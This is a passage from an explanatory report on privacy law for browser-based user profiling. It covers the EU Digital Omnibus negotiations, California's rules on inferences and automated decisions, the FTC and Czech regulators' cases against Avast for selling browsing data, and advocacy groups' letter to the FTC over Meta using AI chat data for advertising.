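### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers are reconsidering several of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The member states' governments agreed their position on its data rules on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They can negotiate with the European Parliament only after it adopts its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027. None of the proposed changes to the GDPR or the ePrivacy rule had become law by early December 2026.

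The Commission wanted to move the rule on device access into the GDPR where personal data are involved, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. The digital rights network EDRi objected in *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy* (2026) that this would create two overlapping sets of rules with an unclear boundary between them. The Commission also wanted websites to obey consent signals sent by browsers.

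*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the governments rejected both ideas. They would keep the cookie rule where it is and allow six purposes without consent, including measuring adverts based only on the page on screen. After a refusal, a website would have to wait four months before asking again.

A new article on AI matters more for browser profiles. Cornelißen reports that the governments' text would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the ground of legitimate interest. Many already do so, but lawyers dispute whether the law allows it. The change would strengthen Mozilla's case for the Vienna memory, though the bread memory would still need an exception under Article 9. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) criticises the governments' position for making data easier to use,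 often by weakening privacy.

Accounts differ on how the text defines personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the governments kept the existing definition, while Rijo describes a "relative" one, under which the same data can be personal for one company and not for another. Both may be right, because the CJEU had already interpreted the existing definition as relative in 2025. An early draft had dropped the Commission's changes to this definition and to Article 22, and EDRi welcomed their removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

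### California's rules on inferences and browsers

The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information explicitly covers browsing and search history, as well as inferences drawn from such data to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, "psychological trends", behaviour or abilities. A Big Five score inferred from web pages fits that description closely. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to see such inferences, even if the business generated them itself.

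The law applies only to businesses above certain sizes, and only to data they collect or hold. It probably doesn't cover a profile that never leaves the user's computer, but it does cover page titles sent to a company's server. The right to deletion covers information collected "from" the consumer, so a business could argue that it doesn't have to delete its own conclusions about them. People can still ask the business to correct inaccurate conclusions.

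California also differs from the EU on sensitive data. Consumers can limit how businesses use this data, unless a business collects it without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. In the EU, that purpose is irrelevant under C-252/21. A company that unintentionally learned about Nadia's health from her recipes would therefore face fewer restrictions in California than in France.

New state regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and their main duties start on 1 January 2027. They apply when software replaces, or largely replaces, human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. Businesses must warn people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Choosing adverts is not a significant decision under these rules. Employers must also carry out a risk assessment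 before using software to infer workers' or applicants' traits from systematic observation.

From the same date, the California Opt Me Out Act requires every browser to include a setting that sends websites a signal not to sell or share the user's data. Businesses covered by the privacy act must already obey such signals. Firefox has such a setting, called Global Privacy Control. The signal limits what websites do with visitors' data but does not stop the browser itself from building a profile.

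### The FTC's case against Avast

The clearest enforcement case so far was against Avast, an antivirus company that sold browsing data. Avast settled with the FTC but disputed the agency's account, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC Accuses Avast of Selling Customer Browsing Data to Advertisers*.

The FTC alleged that, from at least 2014, Avast's antivirus programs and browser extensions recorded the pages people visited and their searches. Avast had advertised these products as protection against tracking, with promises such as "shield your privacy". In 2013 it had bought a rival, Jumpshot, which it turned into a data business. Jumpshot sold the records to more than 100 customers between 2014 and 2020, including advertisers, investment companies and data brokers. The sales brought in tens of millions of dollars, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*.

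Avast used its own algorithm to remove identifying details before the sale, but the records still contained a lasting identifier for each browser, every page visited, exact times and the user's city. Most people's lists of four favourite sites are unique, so such records are easy to match with other data. One contract gave the advertising group Omnicom every click from half of Avast's customers in six countries and allowed it to combine them with data brokers' records, person by person. The data included visits to pages about religion, political candidates and breast cancer, according to the FTC's guidance for businesses.

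Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020. The company calls this voluntary, while the FTC notes that it followed the agency's formal demand for information.

In February 2024 the FTC charged Avast with three violations:

- collecting, indefinitely storing and selling detailed browsing data without adequate notice or consent, which it called unfair;
- promising to stop tracking while failing to disclose its own, which it called deceptive;
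- falsely claiming that it would share data only in aggregate and anonymous form.

The order bans Avast from selling or licensing browsing data from its own products for advertising, and requires explicit consent before it sells data from other brands' products. Avast must delete the data it gave Jumpshot and any models or algorithms built from that data, and tell the buyers to do the same. It must also have a privacy programme, which outside assessors will check every two years for 20 years.

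The FTC made the order final in June 2024 by a vote of 3–0, with two commissioners not taking part. Avast paid $16.5 million. The FTC reported that it sent notices to 3,690,813 people who had bought Avast's software. It later paid nearly $15.3 million to 103,152 successful claimants, an average of about $148 each. These claimants were fewer than 3% of the people notified. People who had used only the free version apparently received nothing.

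The Czech data protection regulator fined Avast about €13.9 million for the same kind of transfers, in a decision that became final in April 2024. EDPB's *Czech SA imposed fine of 13.9 million EUR* (2024) reports that the transfers affected roughly 100 million people between April and July 2019, so the fine came to about 14 cents per person. The regulator concluded that even an incomplete browsing history without names can be personal data, because a buyer could re-identify at least some of the users.

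Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024), the three commissioners who approved the case against Avast, called browsing data "intrinsically sensitive" in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* and warned that any business that sells or shares it without people's permission may be breaking the law. No court has tested that view, because Avast settled, and by October 2025 other commissioners were running the agency. The deception charges have a stronger legal basis. A company that promised to keep an assistant's profile of a user on the device, and then sold it, would be doing much the same thing as Avast.

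### A letter about adverts based on AI chats

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistants to personalise content and adverts. It said it would not use chats about subjects such as religion, health or politics to choose adverts, and it initially left out the EU, the UK and South Korea.

Four weeks later, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 35 other groups asked the FTC to investigate. EPIC's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) is a letter, not a formal legal complaint, so it did not oblige the agency to act. The groups called the plan deceptive, because people don't expect their private chats to be used for adverts, and unfair, because users had no way to opt out. They also argued that a 2020 FTC order already requires Meta to assess the privacy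 risks of any new use of data. They asked the agency to suspend the plan while it investigated and to treat chats as sensitive data that need opt-in consent.

Their deception claim is weaker than the one against Avast, which secretly did what it had promised to prevent. Meta announced its plan in advance and emailed users. The groups reply that the email was too brief, and that Meta's earlier notices mentioned using chats to train AI but not to choose adverts. Their unfairness claim doesn't depend on what Meta disclosed, but the FTC would have to show a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid. Meta could answer that nobody has to use its assistant.
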